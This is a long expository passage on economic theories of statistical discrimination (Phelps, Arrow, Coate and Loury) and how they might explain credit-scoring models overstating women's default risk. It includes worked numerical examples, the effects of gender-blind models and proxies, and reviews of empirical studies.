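Aigner and Cain deny that Phelps's model describes economic discrimination between groups. An earlier version of their article, *A Statistical Theory of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1974), tests whether employers pay people less than their expected output and whether a group's total pay is out of proportion to its total output. When the groups have equal ability, Phelps's employers pass both tests. They pay every worker what they expect her to produce, and the average wage is the same in each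 group. Members of the group with noisier tests earn less than others at high scores and more at low scores, and the differences cancel out.

The lender's errors do not cancel out for any one person. If the lender requires a prediction of at least 620, a woman whose true creditworthiness is 660 has a 66% chance of getting a loan, while an equally creditworthy man has a 92% chance. If their true creditworthiness is 580, she has a 12% chance and he has a 4% chance. Noise hurts creditworthy women and helps uncreditworthy ones. Comparing women and men with the same prediction would not reveal this, because at every prediction the lender's underestimates of some women balance its overestimates of others. Phelps insists that statistical discrimination is no less damaging to its victims than other discrimination, and that social policy has just as much reason to counter it.

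Aigner and Cain also accept that a cut-off can produce economic discrimination between groups. In their extreme example, the test is perfect for white workers and useless for black workers, and the minimum ability for hiring is roughly the average. Half of the white workers get jobs and none of the black workers do, even though both groups are equally able. Aigner and Cain think a cut-off fits college admissions better than the labour market, where a weaker candidate can usually find work at a lower wage. Lending is often closer to college admissions, since a refused applicant gets no loan.

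### Lenders that dislike uncertainty

So far the lender has cared only about the average outcome. Aigner and Cain also consider an employer who dislikes uncertainty and subtracts a penalty for it from each prediction:

value of an applicant = q̂ − k × (1 − γ)Var(q)

The expression after *k* is the variance of true creditworthiness among people with the same signal, and *k* measures how much the lender dislikes it. In the running example, this variance is 500 for men and 1,250 for women. If *k* is 0.02, men lose 10 points and women lose 25. To reach 620 after the penalty, a man needs a prediction of 630 and a woman needs 645. The lender approves 25% of the men and 10% of the women. The approved women are now more creditworthy than the approved men, averaging 662 against 657.

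This version predicts a gap in the right direction. A lender that sets individual interest rates would charge women more than their expected losses justify, so its loans to women would be more profitable. But it would not overstate women's risk, because it would add the penalty to an accurate prediction. This version therefore cannot explain why the model that Coots and colleagues rebuilt predicted too many defaults by women. The extra return that their lender demanded for risk also should have made loans to men more profitable than loans to women.

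Aigner and Cain also give reasons to doubt that the penalty would be large. Large firms can absorb the occasional bad hire, less cautious employers would bid for the undervalued workers, and a big penalty would give someone an incentive to develop a better test for the group. They think wage gaps of 10 to 30 percent are too big for risk aversion to explain.

Their argument is stronger for loans than for jobs because a worker's output can vary widely, while in the simplest case a borrower either repays or defaults. If women with noisy files and men with clean files both default at a rate of 8%, a loan to one of the women carries the same risk as a loan to one of the men, and noise has no further effect once the lender has worked out that rate.

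Blattner and Nelson (2021), however, note in *How Costly is Noise?* that default risk does not fall in a straight line as creditworthiness rises, so borrowers in the group with noisier signals will default more often at the same average creditworthiness. Suppose the odds of default double with every 40 points lost, and someone whose creditworthiness is exactly 620 has an 8% risk. In the running example, men with a prediction of 620 would then default at a rate of 8.5% and women at 9.2%. Even a lender that was indifferent to risk would charge these women more, because they would in fact default more often.

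A lender with many loans has to worry about uncertainty that affects all of them together. If 10,000 women each have an independent 8% risk of default, the number of defaults will typically differ from 800 by only about 27. But if the lender doesn't know whether women's true default rate is 6% or 10%, it could face 600 defaults or 1,000, and making more loans would not protect it. A lender with little experience of lending to women might reasonably charge for that uncertainty, but the charge should disappear after a few thousand loans, when the lender has learned the rate. A very small lender, or a loan officer whose bonus depends on a few dozen borrowers, might also charge for uncertainty. These reasons don't apply to a large automated lender with years of data on women.

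### Noisy files in American mortgage lending

Blattner and Nelson measured how noisy real credit files are. They combined the credit reports of 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017 with property records and marketing data. They compared minority mortgage applicants with other applicants, and the poorest quarter of applicants with the rest, but did not compare women with men.

To measure the risk of people who never got a mortgage, the researchers checked whether each person fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying. They could do this because more than 90% of applicants had some other kind of credit. The standard score they tested, VantageScore 3.0, was less informative for disadvantaged groups. Its AUC, which measures how well a score ranks borrowers by risk, was 7% lower for minority applicants and 9% lower for the poorest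 quarter.

To test whether the scoring method caused the accuracy gap, the researchers trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. Training a separate model for each group or giving minority applicants more weight hardly reduced the gap. Differences in the content of credit files, including the number of accounts, past defaults and the mix of loans, mattered much more and explained about half of it. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two.

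Blattner and Nelson estimated the effect on approvals with a model much like Phelps's, in which creditworthiness and noise are normally distributed. To measure how often marginal borrowers default, they used the timing of government inspections that check whether banks serve poorer neighbourhoods. Banks lend more freely just before an inspection, so the additional borrowers are the marginal ones. The researchers estimated that the standard deviation of the noise in scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. If the scores had been equally precise, lenders would have approved 8 percentage points more of the minority applicants, closing about half of the gap in approval rates. For low-income applicants, the gain was only 0.8 points.

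So noise can have large effects on who gets a loan, but the theory doesn't establish whether it affects women in this way. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, observes that economic theories do little to explain why one group rather than another is at a disadvantage. The best evidence on gender is Liu and Liang's finding that American credit scores predict default slightly better for men. Women's files may therefore be a little noisier, but nothing suggests a difference as large as the one in the running example.

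### When the lender reads every signal alike

Blattner and Nelson also warn against treating every miscalibrated score as biased. In their simulations, noise alone could produce different default rates at the same score if the groups' underlying risks differed. This doesn't contradict the proof above, which assumes that the lender uses the right average and reliability for each group. Phelps mentions that the Boston Symphony Orchestra could not do this because it auditioned musicians behind an opaque screen. A lender that must ignore gender is in a similar position.

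In the running example, with equal numbers of women and men, such a lender would underrate women with poor signals and overrate women with good ones. It would predict about 561 for everyone with a signal of 540, although the women with that signal average 570, and about 639 for everyone with a signal of 660, although the women average 630. These errors cancel out across all applicants, but the lender refuses those with the worst signals, so on average it would overrate the women it approves. Approved women would be underrated only if men had the noisier files, and Liu and Liang's result is evidence of the opposite.

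The pattern across scores doesn't fit the model either. If noisier files explained the gap, women would default less than men at poor scores and more at good ones. On the Lithuanian lending platform, women defaulted less in both the risky and the safe rating categories, with a larger gap in the risky ones. Noisier files could have contributed to that larger gap, but they could not have produced women's advantage in the safe categories. Aigner and Cain had a similar problem with wages. Their model implied that black workers with low scores would earn more than white workers with the same scores, but they knew of no data showing this.

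### More general versions of the model

Phelps's formula treats creditworthiness as a single number with a bell-shaped distribution. Chambers and Echenique (2018), in *A characterization of "Phelpsian" statistical discrimination*, drop both assumptions. In their model, an employer sees a signal about a worker, assigns her the most suitable task and pays what it expects her to contribute. Their example has three types of worker, equally common in two groups. In one group the signal identifies the first type but doesn't distinguish the other two, while in the other group it identifies the third type but doesn't distinguish the first two. Average pay is 1.5 in one group and 1.33 in the other, purely because the employer knows different things about them. They prove that such gaps are impossible only if each mix of skills could have come from just one distribution of signals.

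*Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness* (2022) uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell to argue that such discrimination is inevitable. The theorem states that one source of information is more informative than another exactly when every decision-maker would do at least as well with it as with the other. If two groups' signals are not equally informative, at least some employers will therefore pay the groups differently on average.

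In Aigner and Cain's basic model, the groups earn the same on average because the employer decides only what to pay. A lender can also refuse applicants, and better information helps it choose whom to refuse. One measure of the benefit is how far approved applicants exceed the minimum score, averaged over all applicants with refusals counted as zero. With a minimum of 620 in the running example, the benefit is 9.6 points for men and 6.3 for women. With a minimum of 560, it is 44.5 for men and 42.3 for women, even though the lender then approves more women than men. Men are worth more to the lender in both cases, but its predictions for women are still correct.

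All these results assume that employers know the true distribution of skills. In *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination*, Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2026) allow employers to be wrong, and split the effect of better information on a group's average pay into two parts. One part comes from matching people to more suitable tasks and is never negative. The other comes from correcting employers' beliefs and is zero if those beliefs were already accurate. In one of their examples, three-quarters of the workers are highly skilled but employers think only a quarter are. Revealing everyone's skill raises average pay from 0.375 to 0.8125. Of that 0.4375 increase, 0.25 comes from correcting the belief and 0.1875 from better matching.

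By this reasoning, if lenders underestimate women, more informative files should improve women's treatment on average. The gap with men may not narrow, however, because men's treatment may improve more. Escudé and colleagues show that the gap is sure to narrow when the new information is nearly complete. It also narrows when several stricter conditions all hold. Two of these are that employers overestimate one group and underestimate the other, and that the new information is too slight to change anyone's task. If any of the stricter conditions fails, the gap may widen.

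Noise can also create a real difference between the groups a lender is judging. Fang and Moro describe a 1983 model by Lundberg and Startz in which workers decide how much to invest in their skills before employers see a signal. Employers raise their estimate of a worker's productivity by only a share γ of any improvement in the signal, so workers invest in proportion to γ. With the reliabilities in the running example, women would invest only five-eighths as much as men. They would then be less productive on average, and employers' lower expectations of them would be accurate.

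## Does Arrow's model of self-fulfilling beliefs explain the gap?

Every version of Phelps's theory, including Lundberg and Startz's, assumes a difference between the groups, either in their averages or in how well a signal describes their members. In Kenneth Arrow's theory, the groups start out identical, and one comes to perform worse because employers expect it to.

*The Theory of Discrimination* (Arrow 1971; revised in Ashenfelter and Rees's *Discrimination in Labor Markets*, 1973) is about employers, but its argument can be restated for lenders.

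### How a belief produces its own evidence

Suppose a lender believes that few women have prepared to borrow, for example by saving, keeping a steady job or building a history of bills paid on time. It can't see who has prepared, so it demands a better credit file from women than from men. A prepared woman is now less likely to get a loan than an equally prepared man. Because preparing takes effort and money, fewer women find it worthwhile, which makes the lender's belief true and women as a group worse credit risks than men.

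This is a self-fulfilling equilibrium, in which a belief about a group leads its members to behave in ways that confirm it. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) points out that group identity is then informative only because employers expect it to be. The employers are acting rationally on accurate statistics, but it is a mistake to infer from those statistics that the group is inherently limited.

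Arrow's own version works through pay. As Fang and Moro set it out, an employer has to spend an amount *r* on each recruit to find out whether she is skilled. A skilled worker produces *f*, and a share π of her group is skilled. Competition between employers eliminates profit, which determines the wage *w* of the group's skilled workers:

r = π(f − w), so w = f − r/π

Employers test workers to find the skilled ones and deduct the cost of testing from skilled workers' wages. They have to test more people to find each skilled worker in a less skilled group, so skilled workers in that group earn less. If a skilled worker produces 100 and each test costs 20, skilled workers earn 75 in a group that is 80% skilled and 50 in a group that is 40% skilled. People train only if the extra pay exceeds the cost of training, so the lower wage can keep the skilled share at 40%.

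Coate and Loury changed this set-up because unequal pay for the same work is illegal and fairly easy to detect. In their model, employers pay everyone in a job the same but can be stricter with one group when deciding who gets the better job. In lending, Arrow's wages correspond to interest rates, and Coate and Loury's job assignments to approvals.

### Two groups that start out identical

Suppose a lender has a test that 90% of prepared applicants and 40% of unprepared applicants pass. A fifth of people can prepare at no cost, perhaps because they would save anyway. For the rest, the cost of preparing is spread evenly from 0 to 1, where 1 is the value of a loan to the borrower. The lender approves only applicants who are at least 60% likely to be prepared. All these numbers are the same for women and men.

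If the lender approves everyone who passes, preparing raises a person's chance of a loan from 40% to 90%, which is worth 0.5. Everyone whose cost is below 0.5 therefore prepares. That is the fifth with no cost and half of the others, or 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. The chance that an applicant who passes is prepared is then

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 77%

so the lender is right to approve her. If it approves nobody, preparing is worth nothing, and only the fifth with no cost prepare. The same calculation then gives 36%, so the lender is right to refuse. One group can settle in the first state and an identical group in the other:

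| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share the lender believes is prepared | 60% | 20% |
| Chance that an applicant who passes is prepared | 77% | 36% |
| Chance that an applicant who fails is prepared | 20% | 4% |
| Lender's policy | Approves those who pass | Approves nobody |
| Value of preparing | 0.5 | 0 |
| Share who prepare | 60% | 20% |

The lender is willing to approve applicants who pass if it believes that at least 40% of their group is prepared. If it initially guesses 45% for men and 35% for women, 60% of men and 20% of women in the next generation will be prepared, and this gap will persist.

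In this example the lender gains nothing by discriminating. Its 60% requirement is the break-even point for a lender that earns 2 on each prepared borrower and loses 3 on each unprepared one. It makes 60 on every hundred men who apply and nothing on women, and excluding women doesn't benefit men. Economists call this a coordination failure, because women and lenders would both prefer that women were treated as men are and prepared at the same rate. This result depends on the model. In *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (2022), an equilibrium with discrimination can be the most profitable one for the employer.

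A single lender cannot easily end the coordination failure. If it started lending to women who pass, only 36% of those women would be prepared, and it would lose money. More women would prepare if they expected the new policy, but in Coate and Loury's model people do not know in advance which employer they will meet. Suppose each woman meets one lender at random, and a share *m* of lenders approves women who pass. Preparing is then worth 0.5*m*, and 20% + 40% × *m* of women prepare. At least half of all lenders must therefore change their policy for this share to reach the necessary 40%. Coate and Loury conclude that employers would have to act together or the government would have to intervene, although the quotas they examine do not always work.

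### The general form

Coate and Loury's signal can take any value from 0 to 1, and higher values are more likely for qualified people. In lending terms, let *s* be the lowest signal that the lender accepts. F_q(s) and F_u(s) are the shares of prepared and unprepared applicants who fall below it, ω is the value of a loan, and G(c) is the share of people who can prepare at a cost of *c* or less. Preparing is worth ω[F_u(s) − F_q(s)]. A lender that believes a share π of the group is prepared chooses the standard s*(π), which becomes more lenient as π rises. The belief confirms itself when

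π = G( ω[F_u(s*(π)) − F_q(s*(π))] )

Identical groups can end up in different states only if this equation has more than one solution. Coate and Loury prove, under mild assumptions, that it has at least two solutions above zero if, at some standard, more people would prepare than the lender needs to justify that standard. Multiple solutions arise because the reward for preparing is largest at intermediate standards, since preparing doesn't change anyone's chance of approval when the lender approves everyone or no one.

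Some self-confirming beliefs would not last. In the example, a belief of exactly 40% also confirms itself if the lender approves half of the applicants who pass, but the slightest misjudgement would move the group to 20% or 60%, both of which are stable under small errors.

Lundberg and Startz (1983), in *Private Discrimination and Social Intervention in Competitive Labor Markets*, get a similar result from noise alone. In Fang and Moro's account, a worker who invests *X* in her skills raises her productivity by *bX*, at a cost of *cX*²/2. Because employers credit her with only a share γ of that improvement, she invests

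X = γb / c

If perfectly reliable files would lead people to raise their creditworthiness by 50 points, the reliabilities used earlier would leave women's average 15 points below men's. This equation has only one solution, so closing the gap would take more reliable files rather than more optimistic lenders.

### What the repayment records would show

To turn preparation into default rates, suppose that 4% of prepared borrowers and 19% of unprepared borrowers default. Requiring a 60% chance that a borrower is prepared is then the same as requiring a predicted default rate of at most 10%. The lender in the two-state example predicts that 16% of all women would default, and 13.6% of women who pass the test. If it approved 1,000 women at random to check, about 160 would default, as predicted. The experiment also would not encourage women to prepare, because preparing would not change their chance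 of approval.

Random approvals would distinguish Arrow's explanation from one based on mistaken beliefs. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) models a mainstream bank that overestimates how much a minority group's repayment varies. The bank doesn't lend to the group, so it never discovers its error. From outside, this looks just like Arrow's equilibrium, but approving some of the group's applicants at random would reveal the error.

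Onuchic notes that the employer's belief has to be accurate in equilibrium, so the earlier proof about accurate group averages applies here too. Women with a predicted risk of 13.6% default at a rate of 13.6%, so the lender does not underrate them. Women would default more than men with the same test result (13.6% against 7.4% among those who pass). In the European car loans, women defaulted less than men with the same file, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

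A cruder comparison could hide this. In the two-state example women get no loans, but Coate and Loury also describe a test with three results. Only prepared people can clearly pass, only unprepared people can clearly fail, and either may get an unclear result. Suppose the result is unclear for 60% of prepared and 30% of unprepared applicants, and the cost of preparing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 for both men and women. If the lender approves men with unclear results, 70% of men prepare. If it refuses women with unclear results, 40% of women prepare. Both policies are again correct by the lender's own rule.

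| Test result | Default rate of women | Default rate of men |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pass | 4.0% (approved) | 4.0% (approved) |
| Unclear | 10.4% (refused) | 6.6% (approved) |
| All borrowers | 4.0% | 5.7% |

A stricter standard for women has kept the riskier ones out, so women who borrow default less than men who borrow, even though women in general are the worse risk. Arrow's theory could therefore explain why a lender's female customers have the better repayment record overall, but not why women default less than men with the same rating, as they did on the Lithuanian platform.

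The theory could also be reversed, so that lenders expect more of women. Women would then prepare more and repay better, as they do in much of the lending data. But lenders who held this accurate belief would also give women better scores, and women's repayment would match those scores. The reversed theory could partly explain why women repay well, but not why models underrate them.

### Lenders that cannot see gender

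Arrow's loop begins with a lender that treats women and men differently, which most developed countries forbid. Coate and Loury observe that if employers had to treat equal test scores equally, both groups would have the same reason to invest, and the difference between them would disappear. They set this policy aside because no regulator can see everything an employer considers. But an automated lender uses a fixed list of inputs, and a gender-blind model applies this policy. The policy would also remove the difference in Lundberg and Startz's model, because improving the signal would raise a woman's score as much as a man's.

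Equal treatment may not create equal incentives if the same behaviour shows up differently in women's and men's files. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) extends Coate and Loury's model to decision rules that an institution learns from data and updates as people respond. In the extended model, the features of qualified people can differ between groups. Suppose the test in the two-state example is gender-blind, but only 70% of prepared women pass it, perhaps because some of them have household bills in a husband's name. Preparing is then worth 0.3 to a woman, and 44% of women prepare.

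With equal numbers of women and men, 69% of applicants who pass the test are prepared, and the lender approves everyone who passes at a predicted risk of 8.7%. The approved women default at 10.3% and the approved men at 7.4%, so the model underestimates the women's risk. Among applicants who fail, 28% of the women are prepared, compared with 20% of the men. The model overestimates the risk of these women, but the lender refuses them, so they cannot explain the better repayment that researchers find among female borrowers.

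Arrow's model is more useful for explaining a group that actually repays worse, year after year, though nothing about its members caused the difference. The score is then accurate, and a regulator who checked its calibration would find no fault. The model does not explain how the gap began. Fang and Moro note that most theories of this type leave the origin to be explained by history, and *Group Reputation and the Dynamics of Statistical Discrimination* also criticises the earlier literature for not explaining where the first beliefs come from.

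### From job skills to loans

Most of the differences between borrowing and learning a trade weaken the self-fulfilling loop. People have other reasons to save and keep a steady job, so many would do both even if they never expected a loan. In the two-state example, the state without loans exists only if fewer than 40% of people would prepare without expecting a loan. If half would, the lender would approve women who pass, regardless of its initial belief.

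Lenders can also observe much of the preparation. Coate and Loury assume that employers never see the preparation itself, but a bank can look at a savings balance or a record of past payments. Liu and colleagues prove that with a perfect test there is only one equilibrium in which anyone prepares, and in it every group prepares at the same rate. Real credit files are far from perfect, but when a file records preparation directly, lenders have less need to rely on beliefs about the group.

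Borrowers can apply to several lenders, whereas Coate and Loury match workers with employers at random. A single lender that approved women on the same terms as men could give them a reason to prepare, and would then make money on them, but only if women knew which lender it was. That is difficult to know when lenders keep their scores secret. Secrecy also weakens the self-fulfilling loop, since women who don't know that they face a stricter standard have no reason to prepare less.

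But the interest rate gives lending a self-fulfilling mechanism that doesn't depend on anyone's decision to prepare. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of models that change what they predict, gives the example of a bank that charges customers more because it predicts a high risk of default. The higher payments then make default more likely. Scalera and Zazzaro's *Group reputation and persistent (or permanent) discrimination in credit markets* models banks that judge groups of firms by their past default rates. In their model, a bad reputation persists, and it may do permanent harm if high interest rates drive good firms away or stop entrepreneurs from developing their skills.

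This mechanism would also make women's repayment worse, so it cannot explain their better record. But it does suggest that women would repay even better if lenders priced their loans correctly. At the American online lender, for example, women might have defaulted less at the lower rate their true risk justified.

### Experiments and field evidence

Economists have tested Arrow's theory mainly in laboratories, with students playing workers and employers. *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2021) labelled some workers green and others purple. Workers chose whether to invest in training, and firms chose whether to hire them without knowing whether they had invested. For the first ten rounds, training cost purple workers three times as much as green workers, so purple workers could never profit from it. For the next ten, it cost both groups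 the same. All 268 participants could see how often workers of each colour had invested and how often firms had hired them.

The gap narrowed but did not close once the costs were equal. In the three sets of sessions, purple workers invested 50%, 58% and 75% of the time, compared with 83% to 89% for green workers. Firms hired purple workers 52% to 63% of the time and green workers 83% to 90%. A history of unequal costs can therefore sustain a difference after the costs become equal. However, only 12% of purple workers never invested in those ten rounds, and in the sessions with the 75% rate, the difference in investment could have been due to chance. Ten rounds are also too few to show whether the gap would have lasted.

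Discrimination is much harder to produce without such a history. In *Discrimination in the Labor Market*, de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) had 144 people play a version of Coate and Loury's game for 50 rounds, with two colour groups that started out identical. When each employer considered one worker at a time, workers of both colours invested about 73% of the time. After a good test result, employers hired the favoured colour only 3.1 percentage points more often than the other. This figure is inflated because the researchers defined the favoured colour as the one employers had hired more. They report that an earlier experiment by Fryer, Goeree and Holt also found hardly any systematic discrimination. Outcomes without any colour effect are common in classrooms too, according to Veconlab's *Statistical Discrimination*, which offers the game for teaching.

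When a green and a purple worker competed for each job, the hiring gap grew to 25.8 points. An employer with two good candidates for one job has to choose between them, and even a slight difference in past investment can decide who is hired. Lending usually resembles the version without competition, since a bank that approves a man can still approve a woman. A lender with too little money for all its good applicants would be closer to the competitive version.

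Field data are harder to interpret. De Haan and colleagues note that if one group has fewer skills, researchers cannot tell from ordinary records whether its members failed to invest because they expected discrimination or for some other reason. There is some evidence that beliefs affect behaviour at work. Dianat and colleagues cite a study of grocery stores by Glover, Pallais and Pariente, which found that minority workers performed worse under more biased managers.

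In *Born to be Subprime*, Bach, Campa and colleagues studied young people who entered the credit market with a credit history inherited from their parents. Those with such a history started with higher scores, and initial scores had lasting effects on access to credit, including mortgages. The researchers consider this consistent with self-fulfilling traps. But the study doesn't compare women with men. A low score can also persist because someone who gets no loans can't build a repayment history.

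## Why does a model that cannot see gender overstate women's risk?

The lenders in Phelps's and Arrow's theories know which applicants are women and use that knowledge. Most real credit models are gender-blind because the law requires it. Such a model can still overstate women's risk by averaging them with men, even if nobody holds a false belief about women.

### One prediction for two groups

A gender-blind model gives everyone with the same file the same prediction. With enough data, that prediction is the default rate of all past borrowers with that file, women and men together. For a file *x*, let w(x) be women's share of the people who have it, and let p_W(x) and p_M(x) be the default rates of the women and the men. Then

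p_blind(x) = w(x) × p_W(x) + (1 − w(x)) × p_M(x)

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, give the general form of this equation, with insurance claims in place of defaults. If women with a given file default less than men, subtracting each group's true rate gives the two errors:

women's risk is overstated by (1 − w(x)) × (p_M(x) − p_W(x))

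men's risk is understated by w(x) × (p_M(x) − p_W(x))

The errors cancel exactly across all the women and men with that file. The women's error is larger when there are fewer women, because the average is closer to the men's rate.

Suppose 300 women and 700 men apply to a lender whose past borrowers were just like them. In each group, 40% have strong files, 40% middling and 20% weak.

| File | Women | Women's default rate | Men | Men's default rate | Blind prediction |
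|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 120 | 3% | 280 | 5% | 4.4% |
| Middling | 120 | 6% | 280 | 10% | 8.8% |
| Weak | 60 | 14% | 140 | 20% | 18.2% |

If all 1,000 borrowed, the model would correctly predict a total of 89 defaults. But it would predict about 27 by women and 62 by men, when about 19 women and 70 men would default.

With a cut-off of 8%, the lender refuses everyone with a middling file, including 120 women whose true default rate is 6%. It would have refused the men with middling files even if its predictions were accurate. With a cut-off of 9%, it would approve everyone with a middling file, and the error would instead benefit 280 men whose true default rate is 10%.

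The European car loans show the same averaging in real data. In the model that includes gender, a man starts at −7.39 points and a woman at −7.85. When Andreeva and Matuszyk removed gender, everyone started at −7.52. That is 28% of the way from the man's figure to the woman's, close to women's 27% share of the borrowers. The match is approximate because points are not percentages and the other weights also changed slightly.

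### The reverse of Phelps

In the earlier example of Phelps's model, where women averaged 620 and men 600, a woman with a signal of 600 got a prediction of 610. If there were three women for every seven men, a lender that could not see gender would predict about 603 for her. Her prediction would be about seven points lower because the lender would use the average for women and men combined instead of the average for women.

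The lender that cannot see gender still judges her by a group. Her predicted risk of 8.8% is the default rate of everyone with a middling file, and seven in ten of those people are men.

None of this explains why women default less often than men with the same file. If the file contained everything relevant to repayment, men and women with the same file would default at the same rate, and leaving out gender would do no harm. Lindholm and colleagues construct such a case, in which the best prediction is the same with or without the protected characteristic. Coots and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation among many, that the variables lenders may legally use could miss relevant factors, such as informal financial support that helps people through a bad period.

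### Why more data and retraining do not help

Training the blind model on more loans does not correct its overstatement of women's risk. With 400 past loans to people with middling files, its estimate of 8.8% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. With 400,000 such loans, the standard error falls below 0.05 points, but the estimate gets no closer to women's actual risk of 6%.

Retraining doesn't help either. Training produces the prediction that best fits all borrowers with a given file. Lowering the middling prediction to 6% would make it accurate for 120 women but less accurate for 280 men, so retraining returns it to 8.8% every time, as long as the default rates and the mix of borrowers stay the same.

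As with the real lenders, the usual checks would not reveal the problem. In the three-file example, the blind model's AUC is only slightly lower than that of a model that uses gender (0.658 against 0.673), but with a cut-off of 8%, the model that uses gender would approve 120 more of the 300 women.

The prediction depends on the mix of borrowers. With 700 women and 300 men, the predicted risk for a middling file would be 7.2%, and the lender would approve it. A lender with mostly male customers could therefore refuse a woman whom a lender with mostly female customers would accept, even if both used the same method and cut-off.

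New information about each borrower could also help if it captured whatever makes women safer borrowers. Coots and colleagues mention this possibility but note that nobody knows what that information is or how feasible it would be to collect.

### Facts that stand in for gender

Some facts that lenders already collect are partial substitutes for gender. Suppose the files also record occupation, and that among people with middling files, 60 of the 120 women and 20 of the 280 men are nurses. Suppose too that being a nurse does not itself affect repayment. Three-quarters of the middling nurses are women, so the blind model predicts 7% for them. Fewer than one in five of the other people with middling files are women, so the model predicts 9.25% for that group.

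With a cut-off of 8%, the lender now approves the 60 women who are nurses and the 20 male nurses, whose true risk is 10%. The predicted risk of the other 60 women has risen from 8.8% to 9.25%, although their true risk is 6%. A proxy like this helps women whose files look typical of women and hurts other women.

On average, the predictions for women and men with middling files are now 8.1% and 9.1%. The true rates differ by four points, so occupation has restored about a quarter of the difference. There is a general rule for this. If the gap between women's and men's default rates is the same in every file, and W is women's share of all borrowers, then

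share of the gap restored = Var(w(x)) / (W × (1 − W))

This is the share of the variation in gender that the files can explain. It is 0 if every kind of file is equally common among women and men, and 1 if gender can be predicted perfectly from the file.

To find the proxies in the car-loan data, Andreeva and Matuszyk mapped which variables were directly associated with each other, and found that gender was directly linked to marital status, income and occupation. Their regressions show how much of gender's effect these proxies restore when the model leaves gender out. The table compares totals from the models with and without gender, for borrowers with no other points.

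| Borrower | Woman, with gender | Man, with gender | Either, without gender | Share of women's advantage restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married, mostly male occupation | −8.12 | −7.67 | −7.74 | 17% |
| Married, neutral occupation | −7.85 | −7.39 | −7.52 | 28% |
| Married, mostly female occupation | −8.36 | −7.91 | −8.13 | 49% |
| Divorced, neutral occupation | −5.89 | −5.43 | −5.68 | 54% |
| Widowed, neutral occupation | −6.68 | −6.22 | −6.50 | 61% |

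A widow gets 61% of the advantage that her gender would have given her if the model could see it, while a married woman in a mostly male occupation gets only 17%. A widower gets the same benefit as the widow.

Proxies have had similar effects in car insurance. In 2011 the European Court of Justice ended insurers' right to use gender, and many people expected women's and men's premiums to become equal. Andreeva and Matuszyk cite a later study by McDonald, which found that a difference remained because insurers could still use facts correlated with gender, such as the customer's profession.

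Andreeva and Matuszyk also think proxies explain why removing gender did not reduce the car-loan model's accuracy. Proxies may be part of the reason, but the AUC also barely changes in the three-file example, which has no proxies. A stable AUC is therefore not evidence that proxies have corrected women's scores. Removing the proxies (marital status, income and occupation) along with gender did lower the AUC on the test loans, from 0.890 to 0.881.

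Proxies can do more harm when a developer trains a model to meet a target. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) simulated an employer that had always hired based on work experience. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11. They then trained a model to hire women and men at nearly equal rates without using gender as an input. The model met the target by favoring applicants with long hair. It hired some long-haired men whom an ordinary model would have rejected, and it rejected some short-haired women whom an ordinary model would have hired. An ordinary model did not use hair length in these data, because only experience mattered. An ordinary lending model might use such a proxy, since women default less than men with the same file.

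### Can better models work out gender for themselves?

A more powerful model can combine many weak clues. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2018) call this triangulation in *Predictably Unequal?*. In their example, two groups have the same average income, but one has more varied incomes and defaults more at every income. A linear model learns nothing about group membership from income, so it predicts the weighted average of the two groups' default rates. A model that can fit curves predicts higher risk at very low and very high incomes, because people with those incomes are more likely to belong to the riskier group.

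Triangulation differs from flexibility, which is a better model's ability to capture how income or debt affects default. To separate the two, Fuster and colleagues used 9.37 million American mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013 to compare logistic regression with a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees. They ran each model with and without the borrower's race and ethnicity. Accuracy improved most when they both switched to the random forest and added race. Adding race to the logistic regression achieved at most 8% of that gain, so they attribute most of it to flexibility.

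Their study concerns race, not gender, but it shows that a variable that adds little accuracy overall can still matter a great deal to one group. The logistic regression without race overstated Asian borrowers' risk, much as women's risk was overstated in the car loans. It predicted that 0.6% of Asian borrowers would default, even though it included income, credit scores and other variables. Adding race lowered the prediction to 0.4%, their actual default rate. In the audit of the American online lender, a modern machine-learning model also overstated women's risk, even with all of the lender's variables.

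Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) conclude in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* that their default models contain hidden discrimination, even though all twelve passed three standard fairness checks. They used a public data set of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan and trained other models to predict each customer's gender from the remaining variables. The best of these had an AUC of 0.65. Age and marital status were the strongest predictors, and credit limits and recent bills also carried some information about gender.

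The study shows that a file still contains clues to gender after gender itself is removed, but these clues fall far short of the "high fidelity" that Navya and colleagues describe. An AUC of 0.65 is not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. If the model's guesses follow bell curves, clues this weak would restore only about 7% of the gap between women's and men's predicted risks.

The evidence of discrimination is weaker still. The study finds that age and marital status contribute differently to women's and men's predictions, and infers that the models apply different standards to women and men. A model that does not use gender as an input cannot do that. The contributions differ because women and men in the data differ in age and marital status. The models' accuracy of 76% to 78% is also unimpressive. About 25% of the customers in the study defaulted, so predicting that nobody would default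 would be right about 75% of the time and would pass all three fairness checks.

Navya and colleagues treat any trace of gender as harmful. But if women default less than men with the same credit file, such traces bring the average prediction for women closer to their actual default rate. The study does not compare women's predicted and actual default rates, which is necessary to tell whether the traces help or harm women.

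### Weights learned mostly from men

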